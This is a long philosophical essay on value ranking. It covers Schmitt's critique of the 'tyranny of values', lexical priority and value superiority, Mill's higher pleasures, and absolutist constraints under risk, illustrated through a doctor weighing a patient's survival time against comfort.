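In *La tiranía de los valores*, the Spanish translation of his essay, Schmitt starts with the way people talk about values. They practice virtues, apply norms and obey orders, but they "posit" values and then have to make them count. He argues that a value has validity but doesn't exist as a thing does, and that its validity dissolves unless someone keeps asserting it. He infers that whoever speaks of a value wants to impose it. The sociologist Max Weber had held that individuals choose their ultimate values freely, and Schmitt thinks this freedom leads to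 a war of all against all. He thinks philosophers who call values objective, such as Hartmann and Max Scheler, make the war worse, because they can accuse anyone who disagrees of being blind to values.

On Schmitt's account, the logic of values makes it a right and even a duty to subordinate a lower value to a higher one, and it justifies destroying a value's opposite, a "disvalue". On this logic, any sacrifice is justified for the highest value. Traditional restraints on war, such as proportionality, then lose their force, because an enemy who represents a disvalue has no rights. Schmitt points to the debate about nuclear weapons, in which some philosophers of value were prepared to use them because they did not consider physical life the highest value, while others considered it a crime to destroy human life for the sake of supposedly higher values.

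Schmitt quotes Hartmann's passage, including the sentence that places the tendency in human feeling, but he stops after the fanatic for justice, before Hartmann discusses the danger line and the synthesis. He then says that for a jurist's practical purposes it doesn't matter whether the tyranny comes from people's psychology or from the structure of thinking in values. He is equally brief about the idea that a lower value may take precedence when a higher one depends on it, and treats it as a sign of how confused arguments about values are.

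In a review of *The Tyranny of Values and Other Texts* (2020), Sliwowski explains that Schmitt's remedy was to have legislators turn values into calculable and enforceable rules, so that nobody would enforce a value directly.

### What Schmitt wanted from the argument

Schmitt had practical reasons for wanting courts to stop appealing to values. *Indirection and the Rhetoric of Tyranny* (Zeitlin 2020) connects Schmitt's essay with a newspaper column he published several times between 1949 and 1959, at first anonymously. The column called for a general amnesty for Nazis accused of war crimes and defined amnesty as forgetting, together with a strict ban on rummaging in the past.

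Zeitlin argues that the essay's immediate target was a ruling by West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Veit Harlan had directed *Jud Süß* (1940), an antisemitic film that the Nazi Propaganda Ministry financed. After the war, courts twice acquitted him of crimes against humanity, and he returned to filmmaking. In 1950 Erich Lüth, who ran Hamburg's press office, called for a boycott of his films. Harlan's producers sued, and the Hamburg courts ordered Lüth to stop. In January 1958 the Constitutional Court ruled for Lüth. It held that the constitution had established an "objective order of values" that applied to every area of law, so Lüth could invoke his freedom of speech against private companies as well as the state. If Schmitt was right that there are no objective values, the ruling had no foundation.

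Zeitlin makes a strong case about Schmitt's motives. Schmitt collected press clippings about Harlan, complained in a 1953 letter about the persecution of former Nazis, and was himself banned by the state from teaching at universities.

Some of Zeitlin's readings are less certain. The philosopher Karl Löwith, whom Nazi racial laws had forced into exile, criticized Schmitt's essay in a newspaper in 1964. In his 1967 introduction, Schmitt complained that this had dragged his work before a forum "of a wholly other kind", in words close to those he had used about Jews in the 1930s. The German phrase can also be innocent, and Zeitlin at first says only that the echo may not be wholly unintentional. His strongest claim concerns a passage about a 1920 tract that advocated destroying "life unworthy of life". Schmitt says it would be unjust to hold its two authors responsible for the killings that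 followed twenty years later, and Zeitlin reads this as an endorsement of the Holocaust. That reading seems to go further than Schmitt's words support, since he calls the killings terrifying in the same sentence. The passage does fit Zeitlin's broader claim that Schmitt wanted to shield people from blame after the fact.

Schmitt had also once argued the opposite. American Affairs' *Liberalism for Losers* (2021) points out that in 1932 he wanted Germany's constitution to protect substantive values against its enemies, and that in 1958 he was still claiming credit for the idea. The article calls the later essay "almost grotesquely self-serving" but thinks its argument still deserves an answer. The argument is that none of us can be sure our own values will still be in power tomorrow, so we all have a reason to keep institutions that at least appear neutral. This is a good point whatever Schmitt's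 motives, but it assumes only that people in power sometimes impose their values, which Hartmann could readily accept.

### Feeling or logic

Hartmann's diagnosis explains more than Schmitt's, mainly because it allows for the many people who care deeply about something without becoming tyrannical about it. A father who divides his evening between his work and his daughter values both and doesn't try to destroy either. He would be hard to account for if valuing something were enough to make a person aggressive. Hartmann needs to claim only that a tendency toward tyranny is present and that other values can hold it in check. He can also account for the altruist who tortures himself, whereas Schmitt's theory is about people who impose their values on others.

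Schmitt gets from valuing to aggression by adding the premise that no price is too high for the highest value. That premise assumes a ranking of values without explaining why the ranking attracts people, and someone who cares about many things may not accept it. In *Norms Without Values*, Premoli de Marchi (2013) also objects that calling something priceless need not mean that we may pay any price for it. It can also mean that prices are the wrong way to think about it, as Kant believed of human dignity. She adds that Schmitt never shows why differing values must exclude one another, and she traces his confidence that they must to his unproven assumption that human beings are dangerous.

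Hartmann's account also has weaknesses. He makes a claim about "every value" but supports it with only a handful of character sketches, and he says little about why some people succumb while others with the same convictions don't. The narrowness of consciousness can't be the whole explanation, since a toothache also crowds out other concerns without anyone coming to value it above everything else.

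Schmitt is more useful than Hartmann on conflicts between groups. Hartmann's fanatics are mostly individuals, and what goes wrong in their feelings doesn't explain how a government comes to treat its opponents as having no rights. Schmitt describes one way this can happen, in which people identify an opponent with a disvalue and then conclude that ordinary limits no longer apply. This requires no loss of feeling, and a calm official could follow the reasoning as easily as a zealot. But the reasoning depends on ranking values strictly and on treating a person as nothing more than what he stands for, and someone can hold values without doing either.

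The disagreement also matters in practice, although Schmitt told jurists that it didn't. If valuing itself were the problem, courts would have reason to keep values out and rely on rules. But rules also protect some things and leave others out. Premoli de Marchi observes that Schmitt himself treated peace, order and the family as good in themselves in his earlier work. In Lüth's case, the older approach had given his freedom of speech no role in a dispute between private parties, and the court allowed it to count by appealing to an order of values.

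## Lexical priority and other ways of ranking one value above the rest

Schmitt's calm official and the doctor both depend on a strict ranking, in which no amount of the lower value makes up for a loss of the higher one. Economists and philosophers have defined such rankings exactly. Their definitions show how little the lower value affects the ranking of options, and they distinguish strict priority from several similar-sounding but milder claims, some of which are much easier to defend.

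### The definition, and why ties are rare

Suppose two numbers describe each treatment: d, the days the patient will live, and c, his comfort during them. Days have lexical priority over comfort when

(d₁, c₁) is better than (d₂, c₂) if and only if d₁ > d₂, or d₁ = d₂ and c₁ > c₂.

Lexical priority takes its name from dictionaries, where a word's second letter affects its place only among words with the same first letter. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, gives a version for any number of criteria, in which the first criterion that separates two options determines which is better. Zheng, in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, uses the example of Chinese university applicants, who choose a university first and a major second. John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority in his theory of justice.

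Lexical priority is the pure form of subordination, since the lower-ranked value, here comfort, only breaks ties. The size of a difference has no effect either, so a lead of one hour counts for as much as a lead of one year. Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, studied a family of rankings that depend only on which attributes favor each option, and not on the size of the advantage.

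How often comfort breaks a tie depends on how finely the doctor measures survival time. Two treatments may well tie if she counts in whole months, but they will seldom tie if she counts in hours. If survival can take any value within a range, an exact tie is practically impossible. So a doctor who promises to consider comfort "other things being equal" has promised very little.

Someone who makes trade-offs regards many different combinations as equally good, such as a longer life and a slightly shorter one with slightly more comfort. Under a lexical ranking, no two different options are equally good. The economist C. Blackorby, quoted in the teaching notes *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory*, says that "each indifference set is a single point".

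The doctor might give comfort more influence by ignoring small differences in time. Suppose she treats a difference of less than three days as a tie and has to rank three options: ten days at comfort 2, eight days at comfort 5, and six days at comfort 8. She prefers eight days to ten, and six to eight, because each gap is only two days and comfort decides. But she prefers ten days to six, because that gap is four days. Her preferences go in a circle, a danger Fishburn noted for thresholds of this kind. She could avoid the circle by rounding every forecast down to whole weeks, but then a treatment that lasts an hour past the end of a week would beat one that falls an hour short, however painful the longer one was.

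### Four treatments

A different hypothetical patient has about a year to live, and comfort is rated from 0 to 10. The table lists three treatments and the total value of each in days, with a point of comfort worth either five days of life or half a day.

| Treatment | Days | Comfort | Total at 5 days per point | Total at half a day per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 2 | 380 | 371 |
| B | 365 | 8 | 405 | 369 |
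| C | 365 | 5 | 390 | 367.5 |

Suppose five days per point is about right for this patient. A doctor who uses that weight prefers B to C and C to A. A doctor who gives days lexical priority puts A first, because it has the most days, and then B ahead of C, because they tie on days and B is more comfortable. A doctor who gives comfort no weight also puts A first but has no preference between B and C.

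A doctor who overweights length of life, and counts a point of comfort as only half a day, ranks the treatments A, B, C. A lexical ordering gives the same ranking, so nobody could tell from these choices whether she gives comfort too little weight or none when it conflicts with length of life.

The two doctors disagree about a fourth treatment, D, which gives 369 days at comfort 8. If each point of comfort counts as half a day, D scores 373. The overweighting doctor now prefers D to A, since she will give up one day for six points of comfort, but the lexical doctor still prefers A.

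D settles the matter only because of the weight used in the example. A doctor who counts a point of comfort as a tenth of a day gives A a total of 370.2 and D a total of 369.8, so she also chooses A. To tell her apart from someone who ranks the values lexically, an observer would need another treatment that gives up even fewer days. For any finite list of treatments, some positive weight on comfort reproduces the lexical order. The weight only has to be smaller than the smallest nonzero gap in days divided by the largest gap in comfort.

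One choice can therefore refute the suggestion that a person gives a value lexical priority, provided she understood the options and acted on her considered view, but no finite number of choices can prove it. Psychologists who study sacred values, which people treat as closed to trade-offs, face the same problem. Asking the doctor for her reasons gives better evidence than watching her choose. If she wants to know how much comfort is at stake before she decides, she is probably weighing it, even if it never changes her decision. She probably isn't weighing it if she thinks the question is irrelevant once she knows which treatment lasts longer.

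### Priority that depends on how much one already has

Each doctor's weight has been fixed so far, meaning that five days are worth the same to her whether the patient has a week left or a year. A weight can also fall as the patient gets more of the good. Suppose a doctor values time by the square root of the number of days and counts each point of comfort as 0.1. Between A and B, the extra five days are worth about 0.13 to her and the six points of comfort are worth 0.6, so she chooses B. Another patient can have ten days at comfort 2 or five days at comfort 8. The differences are the same, but the extra five days are now worth about 0.93, so she chooses the longer life.

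An observer who saw only the second choice might accuse her of making an idol of long life. A doctor who gave length of life any fixed weight would have to treat the two patients alike, and one who gave it lexical priority would choose the longer life for both. Her choices are easier to justify than either approach, because the first few days may let a patient say goodbye to his children, while the 370th probably won't add anything comparable.

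John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz describe an extreme case in an appendix to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Millian Superiorities* (2005). When food is scarce, any improvement in a person's nourishment may be better than any change in their entertainment, but the opposite may be true when food is abundant. A starving person who ignores every amusement for the sake of a meal isn't idolizing food, though he would be closer to idolatry if he kept the same priority however well he ate.

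People also rank values in general terms, such as by saying that life matters more than comfort. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* explains why this commits them to much less than lexical priority. Happiness may contribute more to a good life than the pleasures of eating, but the best meal of someone's life may contribute more than the happiness of getting birthday greetings from a distant acquaintance. The doctor can't justify her choice at the bedside by saying that life matters more unless she also assumes that any gain in life outweighs any loss of comfort.

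### Why no single number can represent the ranking

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function that assigns each option a real number can reproduce a lexical ranking of two goods that both vary continuously. Subordinating one such good to another is therefore different from overweighting taken to its limit, even though putting a very small weight on comfort often gives the same results as lexical priority.

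Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose such a function, u, existed, with higher numbers for better treatments, and consider only comfort levels 1 and 2. For any length of life d, u(d, 2) must be higher than u(d, 1), so the two numbers mark the ends of an interval. For any longer life e, even u(e, 1) must be higher than u(d, 2), since the longer life ranks higher whatever the comfort. The interval for e therefore lies entirely above the interval for d, and no two intervals overlap.

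Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. Each possible length of life would then have a rational number of its own. But an endless list can include all the rational numbers and cannot include all the real numbers. There are therefore too many lengths of life for each to have its own rational number, so u cannot exist.

The result depends on time being continuous. Zheng proves that a numerical representation exists exactly when every quantity except the last in the order takes only countably many values, meaning values that can be put in a list. If the doctor thinks in whole days and her comfort scale stops at 10, the formula d + c/11 represents her ranking, because an extra day adds 1 and the largest gain in comfort adds only 10/11. Her choices between treatments measured in whole days can't show whether she gives comfort this tiny weight or subordinates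 it. That depends on what she would do if half a day, or a minute, were at stake.

Giving the higher value infinite weight doesn't capture the ranking either. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) point out in *Value Superiority* that if one object has infinite value, it is hard to see how two could be worth more. Yet the doctor thinks two days of life are better than one. On the lexical view, a day has a finite value of a higher order than the value of comfort, so two days can still be worth more than one.

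Lexical preferences don't seem unreasonable merely because no utility function represents them, though some economists have thought so, in an argument that Knoblauch (2003) discusses. As Mandler explains, John Chipman replied in 1960 that an ordered list of functions can represent preferences that a single function can't. Here the list would have two items, days and comfort, and anyone could apply it. A lexical ranking is also consistent, since it compares every pair of options and never ranks them in a circle. It may even be attractive because it is easy to use, since the doctor seldom needs to look past the first number.

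Debreu's result does show that two values can lack a common scale and still be comparable. Chang distinguishes incommensurable items, which no shared unit can measure, from incomparable ones, which are neither better or worse than each other nor equally good. If the doctor says that nobody can measure pain and time in the same units, she may well be right, but that doesn't support always choosing time, because a colleague who sometimes chooses comfort can agree that there is no shared unit.

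### Mill's higher pleasures

The best-known claim that one kind of good outranks any quantity of another comes from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill thought that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, which his critics called a doctrine fit for swine. He answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments are better than those of mere sensation. He left the comparison to people who know both pleasures. If they prefer one and "would not resign it for any quantity of the other" pleasure, Mill concluded, it is superior in quality.

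*Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) finds much the same argument as Mill's in Plato's *Republic*, where only the wise have experienced every kind of pleasure and can judge between them. Aristotle likewise thought that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. Gibbs defends Mill but says that Mill's oratorical style tends to make him overstate his case.

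The overstatement matters because Mill's evidence concerns entire ways of living. He says few people would agree to become a lower animal in return for all its pleasures, and no intelligent person would consent to be a fool. Someone could refuse both offers and still skip an evening of poetry for a good dinner. Refusing to give up all the higher pleasures doesn't show that the smallest amount of them is better than any amount of the lower ones.

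Mill also makes an exception for people in extreme unhappiness, who he admits would exchange their lot for almost any other, even one they think undesirable. This doesn't contradict his comparison of pleasures with one another, but it means that escaping suffering can matter more to his own judges than continuing to use their higher faculties. The exception therefore counts against a doctor who appeals to Mill to justify prolonging a painful life.

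Mill has a harder time explaining why some people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure prefer the lower. He says that some give in to temptation and that others have already lost the capacity for anything better, which he calls "a very tender plant". Both surely happen, but if choosing the lower pleasure is enough to show that someone is weak or incapable, the judges' agreement is no longer evidence that the higher pleasures are better. Mill partly avoids this problem by accepting the majority's verdict when competent judges differ, which at least assumes that a competent judge can disagree with him.

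### Any amount, or enough

Mill's remark about "any quantity" leaves open how much of the higher pleasure it takes to outrank the lower. The philosopher James Griffin separated two possibilities in 1986. In what he called trumping, any amount of one good, however small, outranks any amount of another. In discontinuity, enough of one good outranks any amount of the other, though a little of it may not. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define them as follows:

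- x is strongly superior to y when a single x beats n copies of y, whatever the number n.
- x is weakly superior to y when there is a fixed number m such that m copies of x beat n copies of y, whatever the number n.

Most ordinary goods have neither relation. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but who would presumably change their mind if the Copenhagen trip were a few days longer. Such goods have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough of the lesser good is always at least as good as any given amount of the greater.

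Griffin's example was that fifty years at a very high level of well-being, with deep relationships and an appreciation of beauty, outrank any number of years barely worth living. Derek Parfit similarly compared a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity, an endless life whose only good things are Muzak and potatoes. Each day of the Drab Eternity would be worth having, but Parfit thought no number of them could be as good for him as the century. He and others were drawn to weak superiority partly because it would block what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. If well-being simply adds up, then for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one with vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living.

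Weak superiority is a long way from idolatry. A person could agree with Griffin about the fifty years and still give up one excellent week for a sufficient number of merely pleasant ones. The lesser good still decides some conflicts. The doctor's ranking corresponds to strong superiority, since she thinks that any gain in time, however short, is better than any gain in comfort. (Terms vary between writers. Knutsson calls every kind of superiority "lexicality", and adds that Rabinowicz would probably object.)

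Superiority doesn't require several basic values either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discontinuities support pluralism, because if higher and lower pleasures were the same sort of thing, enough of the lower should outweigh the higher. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this need not happen. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only value, and that pleasures differ only in duration and intensity, can still hold that each additional mild pleasure adds less value than the one before.

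### The sequence argument

The main objection to superiority uses a sequence of pleasures that runs from intense to very mild, each very slightly less intense than the one before. At every step, it seems that enough of the milder pleasures must be at least as good as one of the more intense pleasures just before them. If ten are always enough and the sequence has five steps, then 100,000 of the mildest pleasures are at least as good as one of the most intense, so the intense pleasure isn't superior. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* presents the same argument about bad things, where the conclusion is that enough mild discomforts are worse than any given amount of the most terrible suffering.

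The multiplication relies on three assumptions about betterness. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Completeness rules out incomparable options. The multiplication relies most on independence, which means that replacing a part of any whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Without independence, replacing each of ten pleasures with ten milder ones might make the collection worse, even if each set of ten were at least as good as the pleasure it replaced.

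Jesper Ryberg argued in 2002 that if the first item in such a sequence is superior to the last, there must be a sudden break between two neighbors. He thought such a break implausible and concluded that there are no superior goods. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz replied with an example in which three objects are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further copy of an object adds half as much as the copy before it. Copies of the last object are together worth 2, then 3, then 3.5, and never reach 4, so the first object is strongly superior to the last. But three copies of the middle object are worth 5.25, more than one copy of the first, and three copies of the last are worth 3.5, more than one copy of the middle, so no object is strongly superior to the next one in the sequence.

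Independence fails in this example. Three copies of the last object are better than one of the middle object, but nine copies of the last are worth less than 4, while three of the middle are worth 5.25. Later copies of the last object add almost nothing, so replacing each middle object with three of the last stops being an improvement.

This reply saves strong superiority but leaves a difficulty. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove, without using independence, that if the first item in a sequence is even weakly superior to the last, then some item is weakly superior to its immediate neighbor. Suppose some number of the first item beats any amount of the last. Either the first item is weakly superior to the second, or some number of the second is at least as good as that number of the first. If the latter, this number of the second also beats any amount of the last, so the second item is weakly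 superior to the last, and the same argument then applies to the second and third items. In the example, two copies of the first object are worth 7.5, while any number of copies of the middle one is worth less than 6.

So anyone who believes in superior goods must accept that, somewhere in a smooth sequence, enough of one pleasure is better than any amount of another that is barely less intense. One response is to conclude that there are no superior goods. The other is to accept the result and conclude that weak superiority needn't involve a large difference in value. In 2005 Arrhenius and Rabinowicz said they couldn't agree on which to choose. Ten years later they suggested that the answer may vary by domain. They found such a break hard to believe for pleasures that differ only in intensity, but less troubling if well-being also includes things like achievement.

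Giving up completeness doesn't avoid the problem entirely. A version of the result holds for an even weaker relation, in which no amount of the lesser good is better than a certain amount of the greater one, perhaps because the two can't be compared. Giving up transitivity would stop the argument, but it would also undermine most attempts to say which of several options is best.

Griffin's position is especially vulnerable. On his view, enough of a superior good outranks any amount of an inferior one, but small amounts do not. He also denied that this had to result from diminishing value, and wrote of values that "even remaining constant, cannot add up to some other value". Karsten Klint Jensen showed in 2008 that independence makes this combination impossible, and Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that a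 weaker form of independence is enough, given completeness and transitivity. Suppose that a thousand dull days are at least as good as one excellent day. Then, swapping one day at a time, 18,250,000 dull days are at least as good as fifty excellent years. To hold that the fifty years outrank any number of dull days, Griffin must either say the same of a single excellent day or give up one of the assumptions. Cato leaves open whether some weaker idea of superiority could avoid this result.

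Lexical priority, by contrast, is compatible with all three assumptions. The doctor can accept them and place the break between length of life and comfort. She can also grant that a series of fading pleasures leads from ecstasy to Muzak, but reasonably doubt that any series of slightly worse goods leads from length of life to comfort. The sequence argument is therefore weaker against her view than against Griffin's.

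But the examples that make superiority attractive don't help the doctor much. They compare something magnificent with an eternity of something trivial, and many people find it believable that the trivial good adds less and less value as it accumulates. She is comparing a few days of ordinary comfort with a gain in time that could be as small as a second. As that gain shrinks, its value presumably shrinks towards nothing, while the value of a few days without pain stays the same. To keep choosing time, she has to believe that this relief belongs to a lower order of value, which doesn't follow from life being precious, however precious it is.

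## Strict priority under risk, and when it can be defended

So far, the doctor has known exactly what each treatment would do. No real doctor knows this, and some philosophers argue that strict priority cannot work without such knowledge. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem for absolutist theories, which forbid certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to save them, but nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. An absolutist who holds that killing an innocent person is always wrong has to say how sure of his guilt someone must be before shooting.

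In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that anyone who gives one value lexical priority over another must decide how likely harm to the higher value has to be before that priority applies. They could say that any chance is enough, require certainty, or set a threshold in between, but he thinks all three answers fail.

### When any chance is enough

Suppose the doctor ranks treatments by expected survival, the probability-weighted average of the possible survival times, and considers comfort only when two treatments tie. Ties were already rare when she knew the results, and they are rarer now because two averages would have to be exactly equal. She used to order pain relief whenever it wouldn't shorten a patient's life, but now she can never be certain that it won't. She must withhold a painkiller that has one chance in a billion of shortening her patient's life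 by a minute and no chance of lengthening it, however much he is suffering.

The same reasoning applies well beyond hospitals. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, considers someone who could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, though the drive might kill somebody. If saving a life takes priority over curing any number of headaches, and any chance of a death counts, the friend must go without painkillers. Huemer points out that almost any act might break a promise one has forgotten making, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid nearly everything.

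Treating death as infinitely bad makes things worse. Smith describes a doctor choosing among three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but might also kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and almost zero. An infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so all three drugs come out equally bad, and she has no reason to choose the safest. She can avoid this by keeping separate scores for deaths and headaches, and comparing expected headaches only when expected deaths are equal. She will then choose the safest drug, but she still can't drive to the pharmacy for a headache remedy, because driving slightly raises the number of expected deaths.

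If only certain harm counts, the drive is allowed, and so is almost everything else. A doctor who protected length of life only when she was certain that her patient would otherwise lose some of it would hardly ever have to protect it.

### Small risks that add up

A compromise that applies strict priority only above a threshold of risk can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose an act is forbidden, whatever good it would do, if it carries more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. Below that level, a large enough benefit can justify the risk. If two acts each carry an independent 3% risk and do enough good to justify it, each is permitted. But the chance that at least one kills someone is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or 5.91%, so doing both is forbidden.

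Two acts can each be permissible alone but wrong together. In one of Huemer's examples, a bomb disposal expert can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but it will explode if she cuts both. Cutting one wire changes what happens when she cuts the other. The two risky acts, however, don't affect each other, and each would be justified whether or not the agent did the other. Huemer finds it hard to believe that two such acts could be wrong together.

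Criminal courts show how serious this is. Suppose courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was at most 1 in 20,000, which is a thousandth of the 5% threshold and far stricter than any real court's standard. If every conviction carried that much risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 5% after about 1,030 convictions and approach 100% after a million. Someone who applied the 5% threshold to the whole system would have to close the courts.

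When the favored value is something to promote, the problem is reversed. Huemer's example is a donor who ranks artistic masterpieces above any improvement in the lives of the poor and can support two struggling artists. Each gift's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold for priority, so the money should go to the poor, but the two gifts together pass the threshold. The doctor could face this with two harsh treatments that each have a 3% chance of adding a month to her patient's life. Considered separately, each should give way to his comfort, but together they have a 5.91% chance of adding at least a month, so she must give him both.

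### Counting across acts or across people

Patrick Hawley replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that the threshold should apply to sequences of acts as well as single ones. Someone who has already taken one 3% risk is then not allowed to take another. This removes the inconsistency, but it makes what a person may do depend on the risks they have already taken. Huemer imagines a jury that has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent. It must now be 99% sure of another defendant's guilt, although other juries need only be 95% sure.

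Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, gives a medical example. A doctor has thirty patients. Drug A has a 90% chance of suiting each of them, drug B has a 10% chance, and each drug harms the patients it doesn't suit. Drug A is therefore the best choice for every patient. But the chance that it suits all thirty is only about 4%, so giving it to all of them is about 96% likely to harm somebody. Even a lax rule that forbids an action only when it is more than 95% likely to harm somebody would forbid this, although giving any patient drug B instead would be worse for that patient.

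Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, apply the threshold to the risk each person bears, because they hold that rights belong to individuals. If the two 3% risks fall on different people, nobody bears more than 3%, and both acts are permissible. Courts can stay open too, since a fair system exposes each citizen to only a small chance of wrongful punishment.

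But the two risks may fall on the same person. Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three conditions, each of which needs a drug that might harm her. If each drug carries a 3% risk, the three together carry about 8.7%, and the original inconsistency returns.

Huemer also gives a more disturbing case, in which the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities runs only a 10% risk, so the soldier must choose the missile. To avoid this conclusion, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch would have to give weight to the number of people who are sure to die, which means adding up risks across people after all.

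### A ceiling on the lesser good

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolutism using ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. They cap the total value of the lesser good. In the version in Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 units. Each additional headache cured adds value, but the total never reaches 10, so saving a life for certain is better than curing any number of headaches.

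Because all these values are finite, small risks no longer dominate. In Lee-Stronach's example, a donor chooses between a charity whose mosquito nets are so poor that a donation has only a 1% chance of saving a life and another that reliably cures many headaches. The nets have an expected value of 0.1 and the cures are worth about 5, so the donor should pay for the cures.

The height of the ceiling determines how likely a rescue must be to take priority over any number of cured headaches. If the ceiling is exactly 10, a 99% chance of saving a life is worth 9.9, and enough cured headaches are worth more than that. Life would then keep its priority only when the rescue was certain, which is the answer Huemer considers pointless. If the ceiling is 1, no number of cured headaches can outweigh a chance of more than 10% of saving a life.

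The answer also depends on when the count starts. Suppose the donor has another $1,000 to give. If the headaches already cured count, the next batch adds only about 0.001, and the money should go to the nets. If the count restarts at zero, the money should go to curing headaches again. Restarting with every gift has the odd result that a donor can do more good by giving the same sum in instalments. Never restarting is no better, since the headaches that strangers cured centuries ago would make it less valuable to cure one today.

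Martin Smith objects that a ceiling places different values on the well-being of different people, because the millionth headache counts for less than the first even though it hurts just as much. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, grant that a ceiling looks more promising than infinite value but argue that it "poses myriad problems".

Capping the value of comfort doesn't help the doctor anyway. A cap works for lives because they come in whole numbers, so the smallest possible gain is still worth 10. But gains in survival time can be so small that they are worth almost nothing, and under any cap above zero, enough comfort could outweigh them.

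### Ignoring tiny risks

Another proposal, which Lee-Stronach also developed, is to keep strict priority but ignore risks that are small enough. But people can describe the same risk as one possibility or as many. Smith imagines a pile of ten million identical-looking pills, ten of them poisonous and the rest painkillers. Suppose we may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million. The chance of handing a friend a poisonous pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore, but the chance of handing over any particular poisonous pill is one in ten million, which is low enough. Listing every pill separately therefore makes all ten million outcomes improbable enough to ignore, which leaves no basis for a decision.

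Lee-Stronach suggests deciding whether to ignore an outcome by comparing its probability with that of the likeliest outcome, so that at least one always remains. Smith shows that the verdict can still depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. He proposes ignoring an outcome only if it would be abnormal, meaning it would call for a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need one, such as failed brakes or someone running into the road. Picking a poisonous pill at random from a pile that contains one needs no special explanation, however finely we divide the possibilities.

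A drawback of Smith's remedy is that one poisonous pill among a billion would still be too great a risk to ignore, because drawing it would be no stranger than drawing any other. Someone who ranked life above headaches could drive to the pharmacy but could not give anyone a pill from the pile, even if the drive was far more likely to kill someone.

Each of these replies preserves some form of priority, but none gives a doctor a reason to put a minute of life ahead of a week of comfort. Critics of absolutism draw a broader conclusion. They reason that if some amount of good can outweigh a small risk of violating a duty, it seems that a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk, as Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory*. Barrington thinks a better model can resist this step, but Huemer accepts it and sees no evidence for absolutism that a more moderate view couldn't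 accommodate.

### Priority based on what people owe one another

Strict priorities are easier to defend when they don't depend on one good being worth more than any amount of another. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar develops the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's explanation of why it is right to save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches. Anyone with a headache would have a duty to put up with it if that were the only way to save a stranger's life, so they have no claim to a cure at the stranger's expense. However many people have headaches, then, there are no claims to add up. But nobody has a duty to give up both legs for a stranger, so saving enough people's legs can outweigh saving one life.

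On this account, a life takes priority over headaches because of what people can fairly ask of each other. This explains why someone might refuse to trade a life for headaches without thinking that life outranks everything else. It doesn't settle every question about risk. Lazar points out that if enough people drive to the shops for popcorn, some of them will eventually kill someone, and he considers several ways of extending the principle before settling on one.

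The doctor can't use this explanation, because the extra days and the pain belong to the same patient. Making the patient comfortable wouldn't override anyone else's claim.

### Constraints and goals

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known account of another kind of priority, in which rights constrain what each person may do. Nozick imagines a mob that will riot and kill unless someone punishes a man for a crime he didn't commit. An official who wanted above all to minimize violations of rights would punish him, since the riot would violate many more. Nozick rejects this approach, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights." On his view, the official may not punish an innocent man even to prevent other people's crimes. Seth Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* gives a more domestic example, in which a parent may not neglect her own children to ensure that more children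 elsewhere receive loving care.

A constraint usually leaves room for other goods, because people can fully comply with it. A doctor who never kills a patient has fully complied with a rule against killing, and she can weigh comfort against survival in everything else she does. But if her goal is to prolong life as much as possible, she can always do more until the patient dies.

Constraints also face the problem of risk, since any operation might kill. One response is to forbid harm that someone intends but not harm that she merely foresees, as in the doctrine of double effect. A surgeon can be fairly sure that she doesn't intend to kill her patient. But Huemer replies that people may have intentions they aren't aware of, and that someone can intend to harm a person without being sure whether that person is innocent. A judge who sends a defendant to prison certainly intends to punish him,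 but may not be sure that he committed the crime.

A constraint can also become an idol. Someone who refuses to lie even to prevent a massacre has given truthfulness the same absolute authority that the doctor gives to length of life. Nozick himself left open whether people may violate rights to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

### Threshold deontology

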